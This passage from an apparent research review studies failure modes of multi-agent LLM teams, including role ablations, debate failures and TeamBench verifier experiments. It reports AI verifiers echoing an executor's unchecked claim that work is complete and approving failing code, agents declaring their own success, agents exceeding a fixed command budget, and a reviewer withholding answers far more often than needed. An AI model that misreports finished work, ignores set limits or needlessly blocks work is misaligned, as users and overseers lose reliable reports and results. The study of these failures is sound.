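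Cemri and colleagues also report that systems with explicit verifiers, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, generally had fewer failures than systems without them. But the systems worked on different tasks, and the researchers warn against comparing the counts directly. Writing a small game may offer fewer chances to go wrong than operating several apps.

### Successful runs contain failures too

A type of failure that is just as common in successful runs as in failed ones probably isn't what makes runs fail. Jha and colleagues compared how often types of failure occurred in successful and failed runs of three newer models. Each model worked as a single agent that searched logs, alerts and other data from an outage and named the cause. A judge then compared its diagnosis with the known answer.

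Incorrect verification showed the largest gap between failed and successful runs. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated steps were the most common failure in Jha and colleagues' counts but a much weaker sign of failure, since Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones.

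These agents were checking their own work, so the result is not direct evidence about a separate verifier. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs also follows from how incorrect verification is defined. An agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and then submits it has almost automatically verified something incorrectly, while a run that ends in the right diagnosis gets the label only if the agent made a mistake along the way. It is therefore more surprising that two of the three models reached the right diagnosis in many runs despite a faulty check.

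In a blog post from the end of 2025, the MAST team and IBM (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draw on the outage runs to advise developers not to let a model declare its own success, and to require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before closing a ticket. They counted 2.6 types of failure per run for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. They describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as a cascade in which one small mismatch sets off others, but a count of failures can't show that one caused the next.

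Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, made a similar comparison for debates. They ran 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and studied the 3,211 that ended wrongly after more than one round. A language model summarised each failed debate and proposed labels, which software and the researchers organised into detailed types within six broad groups. Three people then described the failures in 200 of these debates without seeing the labels, and 93.4% of the problems they mentioned fitted one of the detailed types.

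Pitre and colleagues then labelled 500 successful debates, and 91.2% of those also contained at least one error.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Mistakes with tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover from errors | 37% | 94% |

In these figures, successful and failed debates contained similar numbers of reasoning mistakes, but the successful groups corrected them more often. This fits the idea that listening to critics matters more than having them. However, the comparison in the last row is partly circular, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer has not recovered from its errors.

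The two sets of labels also came from different instructions. The prompt for failed debates was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong. For successful debates, the model wasn't given the outcome and listed only errors it could support with quotations. This difference alone can produce gaps between the two sets. For example, communication errors appeared in 34.6% of successful debates and only 18.4% of failed ones, a gap that Pitre and colleagues attribute mostly to the prompts. They advise readers to interpret only the large gaps.

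Looking only at failures can also make debate seem worse than it was, because it leaves out the debates in which a wrong majority was corrected. Across all outcomes on the six tests that didn't involve programming, the majority started wrong and ended right in 20.7% of debates, or about a third of those where it started wrong. It started right and ended wrong in 3.6%. The final answer was right in 55.8% of debates, compared with 38.7% for the initial majority. Accuracy fell only on ethics questions, from 70.5% to 61.5%. Discussion may not have produced the overall gain, because some agents could look up evidence and some teams had a supervisor who made the final decision.

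### From a common failure to its cause

The choice of labels limits what an annotator can find. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent methods in one code base, examined failures of AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each task. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, more than half of the failures on MMLU-Pro and a set of competition maths problems were formatting errors. For example, the model did not list the recruited agents in the format the software required, so the system never produced an answer. MAST has no type for such errors, so an annotator using it would have to choose the nearest label or leave the failure out. A developer could perhaps fix these errors without changing the roles.

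Labels can also vary when the definitions hardly change. Pitre and colleagues had a model mark premature agreement in 304 debates, then repeated the labeling with nearly identical definitions. The two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of the debates, with a kappa of 0.62.

Even perfect labels would not identify the cause of a failure. Suppose a planner misreads the request, the programmer repeats the same step six times and the reviewer approves the result. The repetition is the most obvious problem in the record, but the program would still be wrong without it. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* therefore describes AgentRx, a tool that looks for the first step from which a run could no longer recover. It derives rules from the specifications of the agents' tools and the task's policies, then checks each step against them. On 115 hand-annotated failed runs, it located the critical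 step 23.6% better than prompting a model to find it. Someone still has to change that step and run the system again to learn whether the change would have prevented the failure.

Pitre and colleagues compared different designs on the same questions. Giving agents access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two tests that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures. A hierarchy made the group change its answer less often but didn't reduce failures overall. Assigning explicit roles, such as sceptic, verifier and evidence reader, had no detectable effect on the failure rate. It also didn't measurably reduce premature agreement or ignored corrections, which a sceptic might be expected to prevent.

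This is better evidence about roles than any count of failures, because it compares teams that have the roles with teams that don't. It doesn't rule out a small benefit, however, and it concerns debates in which every agent could answer the question alone. Removing a role might do more damage in a team whose planner, executor and reviewer depend on one another's work.

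## A planner, executor and reviewer team with its roles removed

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues deleted the role instructions from a team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, and changed as little else in the system as they could.

### The team and its evaluator

The Planner, Executor and Reviewer always spoke in that order. One turn by each made a cycle, and the team had at most six cycles per problem. All three agents ran on the same model, either gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b or Llama-3.3-70B. The problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and for gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b also from SciBench, a set of college science questions. Yang and colleagues avoided multiple-choice tests because a blind second guess succeeds too often on them.

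An evaluator outside the team, a copy of gpt-oss-120b, has the reference answer. It returns a pass, which ends the run, or a fail with a hint for repairing the answer. If the Reviewer doesn't approve an answer, the team starts another cycle without learning whether the answer was right. If a team never submits anything, the software grades its answer once at the end.

In the role-free version, all three agents get the same short prompt, with instructions to continue solving the problem together. Each must give its current best answer and a tag that means "ready" or "continue". The third agent's tag determines whether the answer goes to the evaluator, so this agent still controls submission, as the Reviewer did, but it has no instruction to look for faults.

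### Three solvers in a row

Yang and colleagues counted how often all three agents stated their own final answer in the first cycle, an outcome they call functional collapse. The table gives results on Omni-MATH. The role-free figures come from runs without the evaluator's feedback, but this makes no difference before the first verdict.

| Model | Collapse with roles | Collapse without roles | First answer right with roles | First answer right without roles |
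|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0% | 97.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 84.6% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87.2% | 30.8% | 31.6% |

Most of the change came from the Planner, which stated an answer in at most 18.3% of first cycles with roles and at least 88.9% without them. Even with roles, the Executor nearly always stated an answer and the Reviewer often did. The division of labour therefore rested largely on one instruction in the Planner's prompt, not to give a final answer. The role-free prompt drops that instruction but also asks every agent for an answer, so some of the collapse comes from the new request.

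The collapse did not make first answers less accurate. The same model plays all three parts, so a Planner that solves the whole problem neither adds to nor reduces the team's abilities. With gpt-oss-120b, the accuracy of first answers rose by five percentage points, perhaps because three complete attempts gave the team more chances to find the right answer, though Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

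Other experiments with a single model in every role also found little benefit from roles. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), Orogat, Rostam and Mansour gave GPT-4o-mini various professional titles for work with datasets, and it did no better with any of them than with no role. Extra capabilities helped only when they gave the agent a procedure to follow.

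Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, used a search program to improve a small model's prompts, giving a single agent and a team the same total number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team of planner, executor and critic succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The team also used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search found no useful instructions for the planner or critic, and the paper reports that the critic never changed the executor's decision. The team was at a disadvantage because it had to spread its search over three prompts, but when it received two to three times as much computing, the two systems tied.

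Results may differ when the roles go to different models. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that teams with one model as planner, verifier and executor scored 68% to 73% on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. A team with a different model in each role scored 83.8%, compared with 80.4% for the best team without a verifier. The top-scoring team was the best of several combinations, so luck may explain part of its 3.4-point lead. Much of its larger lead over the single-model teams probably comes from choosing a suitable model for each job, a benefit of dividing the work that role prompts alone can't provide.

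### Answers the Reviewer held back

The two teams in Yang and colleagues' experiment differed most after a wrong first answer. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the role-free team corrected its wrong first answer in 60.9% of these runs, and the team with roles did so in 22.2%. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, 89 were corrected only by the role-free team and 4 only by the team with roles. Final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them. The role-free team also corrected wrong first answers more often in the other four combinations of model and test.

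The likeliest reason is that the Reviewer seldom let answers through. The table covers runs in which the first graded answer was wrong.

| Model and test | Submissions per run with roles | Submissions per run without roles | Runs with roles that never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4, Omni-MATH | 1.27 | 3.20 | 84 of 316 |
| gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 | 3.53 | 51 of 463 |
| Llama-3.3, Omni-MATH | 0.32 | 2.71 | 205 of 276 |
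| gemma-4, SciBench | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3 of 118 |
| gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1 of 124 |

A team that doesn't submit gets no verdict and no hint. The Reviewer's prompt forbids approval in a cycle that has just received a fail, but this rule accounts for only 19% of gemma-4's refusals on Omni-MATH. More than half came before the team had submitted anything. In later cycles where the Reviewer was free to approve, it still refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the role-free team. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent told to criticise will keep searching for flaws.

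To test this explanation, the researchers kept the role prompts word for word but had the software submit the team's answer after every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 problems with gemma-4, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, slightly above the role-free team's 54.9% on the same problems. First answers were no more accurate than before. The team repaired most of its wrong answers once it got enough feedback, so the role prompts evidently hadn't made it unable to do so.

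Yang and colleagues also cut the role-free runs short to compare the two teams after equal numbers of verdicts. The team with roles then recovered 0.9 percentage points more often (margin of error −1.4 to +3.3). The narrow margin makes this comparison look more informative than it is, because the two teams tied automatically whenever the team with roles received only one verdict, which left the shortened role-free run no chance to recover. That happened for 141 of gemma-4's 236 problems. On problems with at least two verdicts, the estimated advantage of roles was 1.8 points (−2.9 to +6.5).

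Submitting more often can also help by giving a team more guesses, since the run stops at the first right answer, much as in the answer-key experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. Guessing can't explain much of gemma-4's result, because the role-free team recovered only 5.1% of the time when it submitted almost every cycle without seeing feedback. Guessing matters more for gpt-oss, whose answers vary more between attempts. On Omni-MATH, its role-free team recovered 24.7% of the time without feedback, not far below the 32.4% for the team with both roles and feedback.

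The hints could have revealed the answer, since the evaluator could see it when writing them. At most 2.3% of the failing verdicts contained the answer word for word, and leaving out the affected gemma-4 runs on Omni-MATH hardly changed the result (59.9% against 21.2%). Yang and colleagues did not check for subtler leaks.

### When deleting a role also deletes the feedback

The runs without feedback also show that a role ablation can give badly misleading results when it removes information along with the role. In the team with roles, each agent receives the evaluator's verdict and hint through a slot in its role prompt, so replacing that prompt with a generic one can remove them too.

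Yang and colleagues created this situation deliberately. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the role-free team without feedback kept the same answer throughout 84.5% of the runs that began with a wrong one. Its recovery rate was 5.1%, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles. Each team solved 1,284 of 1,600 problems at the first attempt, so the whole difference in final accuracy came from recovery.

When Yang and colleagues showed the role-free team the evaluator's feedback, its recovery rose from 5.1% to 60.9% and it overtook the team with roles. Without that test, this comparison would have suggested that the roles were necessary for repair, since the result is highly significant and both teams had the same limit on model calls.

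To avoid this mistake, an experimenter has to list everything that enters each prompt during a run, such as test results, tool outputs and verdicts, and check that removing the role doesn't change the list. Even then, the teams may receive different amounts of feedback, as they did here, because a role can control how often the team asks for it.

### Roles enforced by message formats

If agents ignore their role prompts, a developer can restrict what they send. Yang and colleagues made each agent fill in a form. The Planner's form had no field for a final answer. The Executor received the completed plan and returned a derivation and an answer. The Reviewer could give a verdict, point to a passage and criticise it, but could not write its own answer.

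The Planner now never stated a final answer, though it could still do the calculation. A model used as a judge found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of a sample of first cycles. The Reviewer approved more answers than under the ordinary role prompts, and Llama-3.3's recovery rate rose from 1.4% to 13.9%. The smaller increases for the other two models were not statistically significant. In *TeamBench* (2026), which enforces roles through file permissions, verifiers more often made the opposite error of approving failing work.

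The forms also stopped many runs from finishing. When an agent filled one in incorrectly, the software made it try again, and the run ended if the agent used up its retries. This ended 8.0% of runs with gemma-4, 9.9% with gpt-oss and 17.0% with Llama-3.3. The researchers had decided in advance to count those runs as wrong. Counted that way, final accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points with gemma-4 and 0.5 with gpt-oss, and rose by 1.8 with Llama-3.3, but only gemma-4's loss was significant.

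Without the unfinished runs, all three results would be significant gains of 1.9 to 4.5 points. But a user whose run breaks off gets no answer, so the figures that include unfinished runs are the fairer measure. Some of the trouble was specific to this design, which also hid the team's shared history from the Executor. On 400 problems, restoring the history raised gemma-4's accuracy by 4.5 points, mostly because more runs finished.

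### Correct criticism that changes nothing

Even when the Reviewer finds a real mistake, the Executor may not act on it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this a few months earlier in *Precise but Uncoupled* by comparing the role pipeline with open discussion, in which three peers work on one shared answer and submit it only when all approve. They ran the main experiment with gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems and a replication with Gemma 3 27B on 835 of them.

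| Measure | gpt-oss, pipeline | gpt-oss, discussion | Gemma 3, pipeline | Gemma 3, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a wrong answer | 86.1% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 72.2% |
| Correct warnings after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% | 9.2% | 74.2% |
| Correct warnings after which the answer became right | 5.1% | 28.6% | 0.9% | 17.4% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% | 65.6% | 58.7% |

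The pipeline's reviewer was more precise with both models, but its correct criticism had much less effect on the next answer (critique uptake, second row of the table). A developer who tested only the reviewer would have preferred the pipeline and missed this problem.

High uptake doesn't guarantee a better system, however. With Gemma 3, the pipeline's uptake was only 9.2%, but its final accuracy was higher than the discussion's, and it made about 23 model calls per problem compared with 130. Uptake also counts any change of answer, and the discussing agents changed theirs readily. With gpt-oss, they did so after 64.8% of false alarms, compared with 19.9% in the pipeline. A team that ignores good criticism may also ignore bad criticism and so keep its right answers.

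The pipeline's uptake was low, and when its answer did change after a correct warning, the new answer was right 15.1% of the time, about half the rate in the discussion.

One published case shows how criticism can fail at several points. The problem was to find the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded, and the executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that some larger values also work and proposed the square root of 1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹. The pipeline submitted 1 anyway. Yang, Jiang and colleagues present this as a useful correction that the system ignored. But the right answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, very slightly larger than the reviewer's value, so submitting that value would also have failed.

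The original pipeline delivers criticism in a separate advice field, which the executor can easily ignore. One of two attempts to make the executor pay attention required it to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's point. With this requirement, the share of wrong answers that stayed unchanged rose from 48.8% to 79.2%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could meet the requirement by writing the acknowledgment and then repeating its answer.

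In the other version, the software put the criticism next to the current answer in the executor's working context. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%, but 69.8% of wrong answers stayed unchanged, more than in the original pipeline. The small gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from the executor acting on criticism more often. Chen and colleagues changed how often a model openly rejected a false claim just by relabelling the claim, so presentation can matter, but neither version of the pipeline provided a reliable way to use it.

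The model matters at least as much. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on texts that had to meet requirements such as an exact word count. A program listed every remaining fault, so the quality of the criticism was not in doubt, and each model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

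Model size didn't explain the differences well. On the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B brought 84.6% of Qwen3 14B's drafts to the required form, while Qwen3 14B did so for only 15.8% of the same drafts.

The strongest recent models may therefore act on correct criticism much more reliably than gpt-oss-120b or Gemma 3. But correcting a word count is easier than repairing a proof. The models also had good reason to trust the program's feedback, whereas an executor has to judge whether the reviewer is right.

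### How far the results carry

The comparisons that matter most here are exploratory, because Yang and colleagues added the role-free team with feedback and the forced submissions after preregistering the study. Their main preregistered question was whether enforcing roles affects some models more than others, and they found no significant difference. When they ran the role-free team with gemma-4 a second time, its recovery rate on Omni-MATH was similar (58.6%, compared with 60.9% in the first run), but its lead on SciBench fell just short of significance. They ran the forced-submission test only once, with one model.

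A scoring defect adds some uncertainty. The software graded the last answer a team submitted but recorded the last answer it held. The two differed in 17% of the runs where gemma-4's team with roles first answered wrongly on Omni-MATH. Grading the held answers instead narrows the gap in recovery and shifts the comparison at equal numbers of verdicts to 2.9 percentage points in favour of roles, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 5.4. The team with roles may have made slightly better use of each verdict, even though it received fewer.

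The study's most important limit is that its evaluator had the correct answers, which few real tasks provide. A run ended when the evaluator passed an answer, so no team could spoil a correct answer after submitting it. The results therefore show little of the benefit of a Reviewer that guards against bad revisions. The evaluator was also one of the three models under test. All the problems were text questions in mathematics and science, and the study tested only one kind of team.

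The pipeline did better in AgentsSci's *Measuring Multi-Agent Scientific Reasoning*, where it beat a single agent on all five benchmarks with both models, by 1.7 to 36.2 percentage points. It also beat open discussion on SciBench with Gemma 4, by 91.3% to 87.8%. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, by contrast, a Gemma 4 team with roles scored 84.6% on Omni-MATH, while a single agent scored 86.9%.

Differences in how the teams submitted answers may explain part of this conflict. The AgentsSci results include the gpt-oss runs from *Precise but Uncoupled*, in which the pipeline could submit an answer that the reviewer had just sent back, as it did with the bounded sequence. The pipeline consulted the evaluator 2.19 times per problem, compared with 1.35 times for the gpt-oss team with roles in the later study. On Omni-MATH with gpt-oss, it also used about 400,000 tokens per problem while the single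 agent used 48,000, so its wins don't show an advantage at a matched token budget.

Yang and colleagues describe the Reviewer's strictness as a design trade-off rather than a defect. Withholding doubtful answers saves evaluations, which is valuable when evaluations are expensive, unreliable or hard to obtain. They measured the recoveries lost to this strictness, but not whether the saved evaluations justify that loss.

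*Precise but Uncoupled* offers a simple way to weigh these costs:

K = (T + λV) / A.

K is the total number of tokens per solved problem, with evaluations converted to tokens. T is the number of tokens generated per problem, V the number of evaluations, A the share of problems solved and λ the number of tokens that one evaluation counts as. With the gpt-oss results, the single agent has the lowest K until λ reaches about 990,000, and open discussion has the lowest K above that. The pipeline never has the lowest K because it needed more evaluations than either alternative, despite having a reviewer. It can still be the best choice on hard problems if a wrong final answer carries a large penalty and λ is fairly small.

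## Verifiers that approve failing work

The Reviewer in Yang and colleagues' team did harm by holding answers back. A verifier can also do harm by approving work that is wrong. Measuring that failure requires a verifier that cannot edit the work, since otherwise it would partly be judging its own edits. It also requires a more reliable way to check the work than asking a language model. *TeamBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, provides both.

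### Separate containers and a fixed grader

The benchmark has 851 task templates. Most are real bug reports from open-source software, and the rest include security, data and incident-response work. Each team has a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier. Each agent works in its own container, a sealed environment that holds only the files its role may use. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot do the work itself. The Executor edits files and runs commands, but gets only a short brief and whatever the Planner tells it. The Verifier reads the full requirements, the finished files and the Executor's test logs, then writes a verdict of pass or fail.

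Therefore, no single agent can do all three of reading the requirements, changing the work and certifying it. An agent can't get around this with a clever command, because the forbidden folders don't exist inside its container.

The Verifier cannot run commands either, so it has to judge by reading the code and the logs that the Executor chose to produce. Its prompt allows a pass only when all requirements are satisfied. A fixed script then determines the true grade by running a list of checks on the finished work. The partial score is the share of checks passed, and a full pass requires passing every check.

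To see what each role contributes, the researchers ran tasks under five conditions:

| Condition | Reads full requirements | Edits the work | Certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Single agent | Single agent | Single agent |
| Restricted | Nobody | Single agent | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner and Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
| Team without Planner | Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
| Team without Verifier | Planner | Executor | Nobody |

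### How much an approval was worth

The false-accept rates come from a separate experiment that tested all 27 combinations of three models in the three roles. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times, for a total of 2,025 runs. The Verifier produced a usable verdict in 1,083 of them.

| Verifier | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
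| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

These Verifiers were usually right when they rejected work (394 of 414 rejections were correct), but their approvals were much less reliable. Of the 669 submissions they approved, 384 (57%) failed the script's checks. About 72% of all submissions failed, so approved work was only about 15 percentage points less likely to fail than submissions overall. Gemini 3 Flash approved 81% of passing work and 77% of failing work, so its verdict gave almost no information about whether the work passed.

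The value of an approval also depends on how good the work was to begin with. Let q be the share of submissions that fail, f the false-accept rate and r the share of passing work that the verifier rejects. The share of approved work that fails is then

fq / (fq + (1 − r)(1 − q)).

With the pooled rates and q = 0.72, this gives the 57% above. If one submission in ten failed, only about 5.6% of the work the same verifier approved would be failing, even though it would still approve half of the failures. A better Executor's mistakes would probably be harder to spot, so f might rise.

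*TeamBench* also gives a much lower false-accept figure, 22.3%, which includes 942 runs that had no valid verdict because the software failed, time ran out or the Verifier never finished its turn. The calculation, 384 / (778 + 942), counts all 942 as failing work that the Verifier did not approve. Some of that work may have been fine. If it failed as often as the work in the other runs, the figure would be about 26%.

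The larger problem is that a missing verdict stops failing work only if the surrounding software holds work back when no verdict arrives. In that case, 22.3% is a fair estimate of how much failing work gets out. If the software releases the work instead, the same assumptions give (384 + 942) / 1,720, or 77%. The 49.4% figure better measures the Verifiers' judgment, but it is biased because GPT-5.4 Mini, the strictest of the three models, supplied just over half of the verdicts. A plain average of the three models' rates is 58%.

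The script may have wrongly failed some of the approved work. The researchers audited the 90 tasks on their leaderboard and kept 57 for which some known solution passed the script and different models got different results. On those tasks the false-accept rate was lower, at 38.7%, but still far too high for a quality gate.

Another part of the audit suggests that limited ability does not fully explain the Verifiers' leniency. The three models judged 285 finished runs from outside the team, without seeing the script's grade. Haiku passed 10.9% of them and GPT-5.4 Mini 9.5%, while the script passed 14.4%. Even if every pass was a mistake, the two models approved only about 13% and 11% of the failing work, compared with 60% and 36% when they were Verifiers. The comparison is rough because the runs were different. Gemini passed 53.3% of the 285 runs and was lenient in both settings.

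### Three patterns of false approval

The researchers read through the 384 false approvals and describe three recurring patterns.

- In an optimistic verdict, the Verifier approves the work without looking at the Executor's evidence. Haiku did this most often.
- In an echo verdict, it repeats the Executor's claim that the work is complete and doesn't check that claim against the requirements. This was most common with Gemini.
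- In a rewrite failure, it tries to fix the code instead of judging it.

They don't report how many approvals fell under each pattern, a count that would help developers decide what to fix. The first two patterns seem easier to address, for example by rejecting any approval that doesn't cite a test result for each requirement. Under MAST, most of these cases would count as missing or incorrect verification, not as open disobedience.

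A careful Verifier could have found many problems in the Executor's work. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained on average 79% of the critical details in the requirements, such as particular names and values, but the Executor's commands and their output contained only 24%. The 24% is a lower bound on the details the Executor followed, since it can act on an instruction without repeating its words. The Verifier had the full requirements and could have compared them with the work line by line.

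### Scores with and without the Verifier

The five-condition test covered 155 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in every role. Removing the Verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points. The Planner added 2.4 points. The full team averaged only 0.5 points more than one agent with full access, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A Verifier that cannot edit files can still lower the team's score by sending work back. On one task, based on a real bug in the web framework Django, the team scored 0.33 without a Verifier and 0.25 with one. The Verifier asked for an overly defensive safeguard, and the Executor broke one of the original tests while adding it. The false-rejection rates don't capture this damage because they depend only on the final verdict and the final state of the work. *TeamBench* attributes the losses on easy tasks to "Verifier edits", but the containers block such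 edits, so rework by the Executor is the likelier cause.

The 5.5-point difference does not show that verifiers generally do harm. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the three Verifiers and also rejected good work most often. On the leaderboard, which counts full passes by 13 models on 90 tasks, seven models did better with a Verifier, five did worse and one did the same. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.8% with a Verifier and 33.3% without, while GPT-5.4 scored 27.8% with one and 34.4% without.

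But some of the evidence in the Verifier's favour looks odd. Haiku's team scored 28.9% with a Verifier and 1.1% without one. Yet Haiku scored 31.1% when it worked alone without the full requirements. Adding a Planner to that set-up could hardly have lowered the score by 30 points, so a fault in the runs or the scoring seems more likely. For example, several models fail to write the sign-off file that the default grader requires, although the published scores are meant to allow for this. For now, whether the Verifier helps or hurts seems to depend on the model and on how success is measured.

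Teams had the largest advantage on tasks where a single agent did badly. On the fifth of tasks with the lowest Solo scores, the full team led by 15.7 points (uncertainty range 5.8 to 25.7). It led by 8.8 points on the next fifth and trailed by 6.8 to 10.1 points on the other three fifths. The researchers suggest that the Planner's guidance outweighs the Verifier's errors on hard tasks, while on easy tasks the Executor already has a nearly correct solution that rework can spoil.

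Part of this pattern would appear even if teams and single agents were equally good. The study used the Solo score both to sort the tasks and as the baseline, so the bottom group includes tasks on which the single agent was merely unlucky, and almost any second attempt would look better there. The reverse applies to the top group. Luck evidently matters in this benchmark, because the outcome changed between repetitions for 28.9% of the team-task pairs in the experiment with 27 combinations. Running Solo again on the same groups would show how much of the 15.7 points is real.

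### Prompted roles and enforced roles

Most role teams rely on prompts alone, without containers to enforce the roles. The researchers compared the two arrangements on 25 tasks, with models from three companies and two repetitions. The prompt-only teams, whose agents shared tools and message history, passed 42.7% of the time, and the teams with enforced roles passed 40.5%. Each figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, so the test doesn't rule out a modest difference.

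Verifiers tried to edit the code far more often under prompts alone (256 times) than with enforced roles (72 times). Nothing blocked the edits under prompts alone, so some of the passes in that condition may be the Verifier's own repairs. This matters to anyone who relies on the Verifier as an independent check, because the same agent may have written the code and then approved it. It may not matter to a user who only wants working code.

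Enforcing the roles with containers barely changed how often agents broke role rules overall, from 6.4% of turns under prompts alone to 6.2%. Executors made their own plans more often when the roles were enforced, 416 times instead of 261, perhaps because they could no longer see the whole conversation. A third arrangement kept the containers and restored the shared history, but a quota problem removed 48 of its 150 runs, and the direction of the result depends on how one counts them.

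### People in the same roles

A small study gave 18 people the same tasks over 40 sessions and graded their work with the same script. One person worked alone in 12 sessions, one person acted as Verifier for an AI Planner and an AI Executor in 17, and three people filled the three roles in 11.

| | Alone | With two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
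| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Certified as passing | Not recorded | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Passed every check | 1 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 |
| Mean partial score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The people who worked with agents mostly approved the result and submitted it. Nine of those 17 sessions took less than three minutes, hardly long enough to compare a program with its requirements. The counts of full passes are probably too low, because the regrading could not fully reproduce one of the tests. But the partial scores also fall well short of complete work, so having a human as the Verifier did not guarantee a real check.

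The human Verifiers in *TeamBench* approved all 11 submissions, though none passed every check. Members of the human teams still rated the Verifier's value at 3.75 out of 5, and only 4 of 32 survey answers named missed verification as a main cause of trouble. *TeamBench* takes this as a sign that the role is useful and that models carry it out badly, but the Verifiers' teammates may not have noticed that verification had failed. The groups also worked on different tasks, and the three-person teams had mostly hard ones, so the scores don't show which arrangement works best.

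### A verifier that knows something the worker doesn't

A checker needs some advantage over the agent it checks, such as information the agent lacks. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that an agent can always choose a valid action only if all the situations that look the same to it share at least one valid action. If two situations look identical but require different actions, an agent following any fixed rule will act the same way in both and be wrong in one. Adding agents that see only the same record doesn't help, much as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof about shared material.

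Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which teams had made, reversed and remade changes to a shared setting, and the model had to say which version was current. The last event was hidden, and three different histories produced the same log, so a guess would be right a third of the time. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes all scored between 12 and 17 out of 40, none significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event raised the score to 40. The tasks were designed to demonstrate the problem, but real reviewers often lack information they need too, for example when they receive the code but not the request it was meant to fulfil.

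Agents can break a rule even when they have the information they need to follow it. One task in *TeamBench* allows the team 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded this limit in all five of Heng's runs, typically using about three times the budget, even though they had a Verifier. When the agents were shown a live count, four runs still went over. No run did when the software refused the 21st command, so it is better to have a program enforce a rule when it can.

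The other possible advantage is skill. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* tested a verifier that reads the plan before the executor carries it out. It checks that the plan covers the whole request, that each step names a usable tool, and that later steps use results from earlier ones. It approves by default and can send the plan back at most twice. The executor was always MiniMax-M2.7, and the tasks came from the tool-use test MCP-Atlas.

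| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 was the better planner, and its review raised the weaker planner's score by 13.9 points. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's plans, the score fell by 5.1 points. The paper concludes that a third agent is worth its cost only when the verifier could plan better than the planner. This makes sense, because a weaker reviewer will tend to replace good steps with worse ones. Having the stronger model write the plan itself scored 80.4% at $0.042 per task, while using it as the reviewer scored 83.8% at $0.039, so reviewing was at least as good a use of it.

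The rule is based on four combinations, each with a margin of error of two to three points. GLM-5.1 also seemed to gain 4.6 points from reviewing its own plans, which doesn't quite fit the rule. In a second test, on questions about company accounts, adding Qwen3.5-27B as verifier raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%. This supports checking plans, but no result shows that Qwen3.5-27B was a better planner than the model it reviewed. In the same set of tests, it planned slightly worse than a much smaller Qwen model.

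### Verifiers written as programs

A model can also write a program that checks the work. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a separate verifier for each task before the agent saw any attempt or reference solution. They gave the agent a list of the evidence the verifier would receive, a searchable library of rules that tasks leave unstated, and nine principles for writing fair checks.

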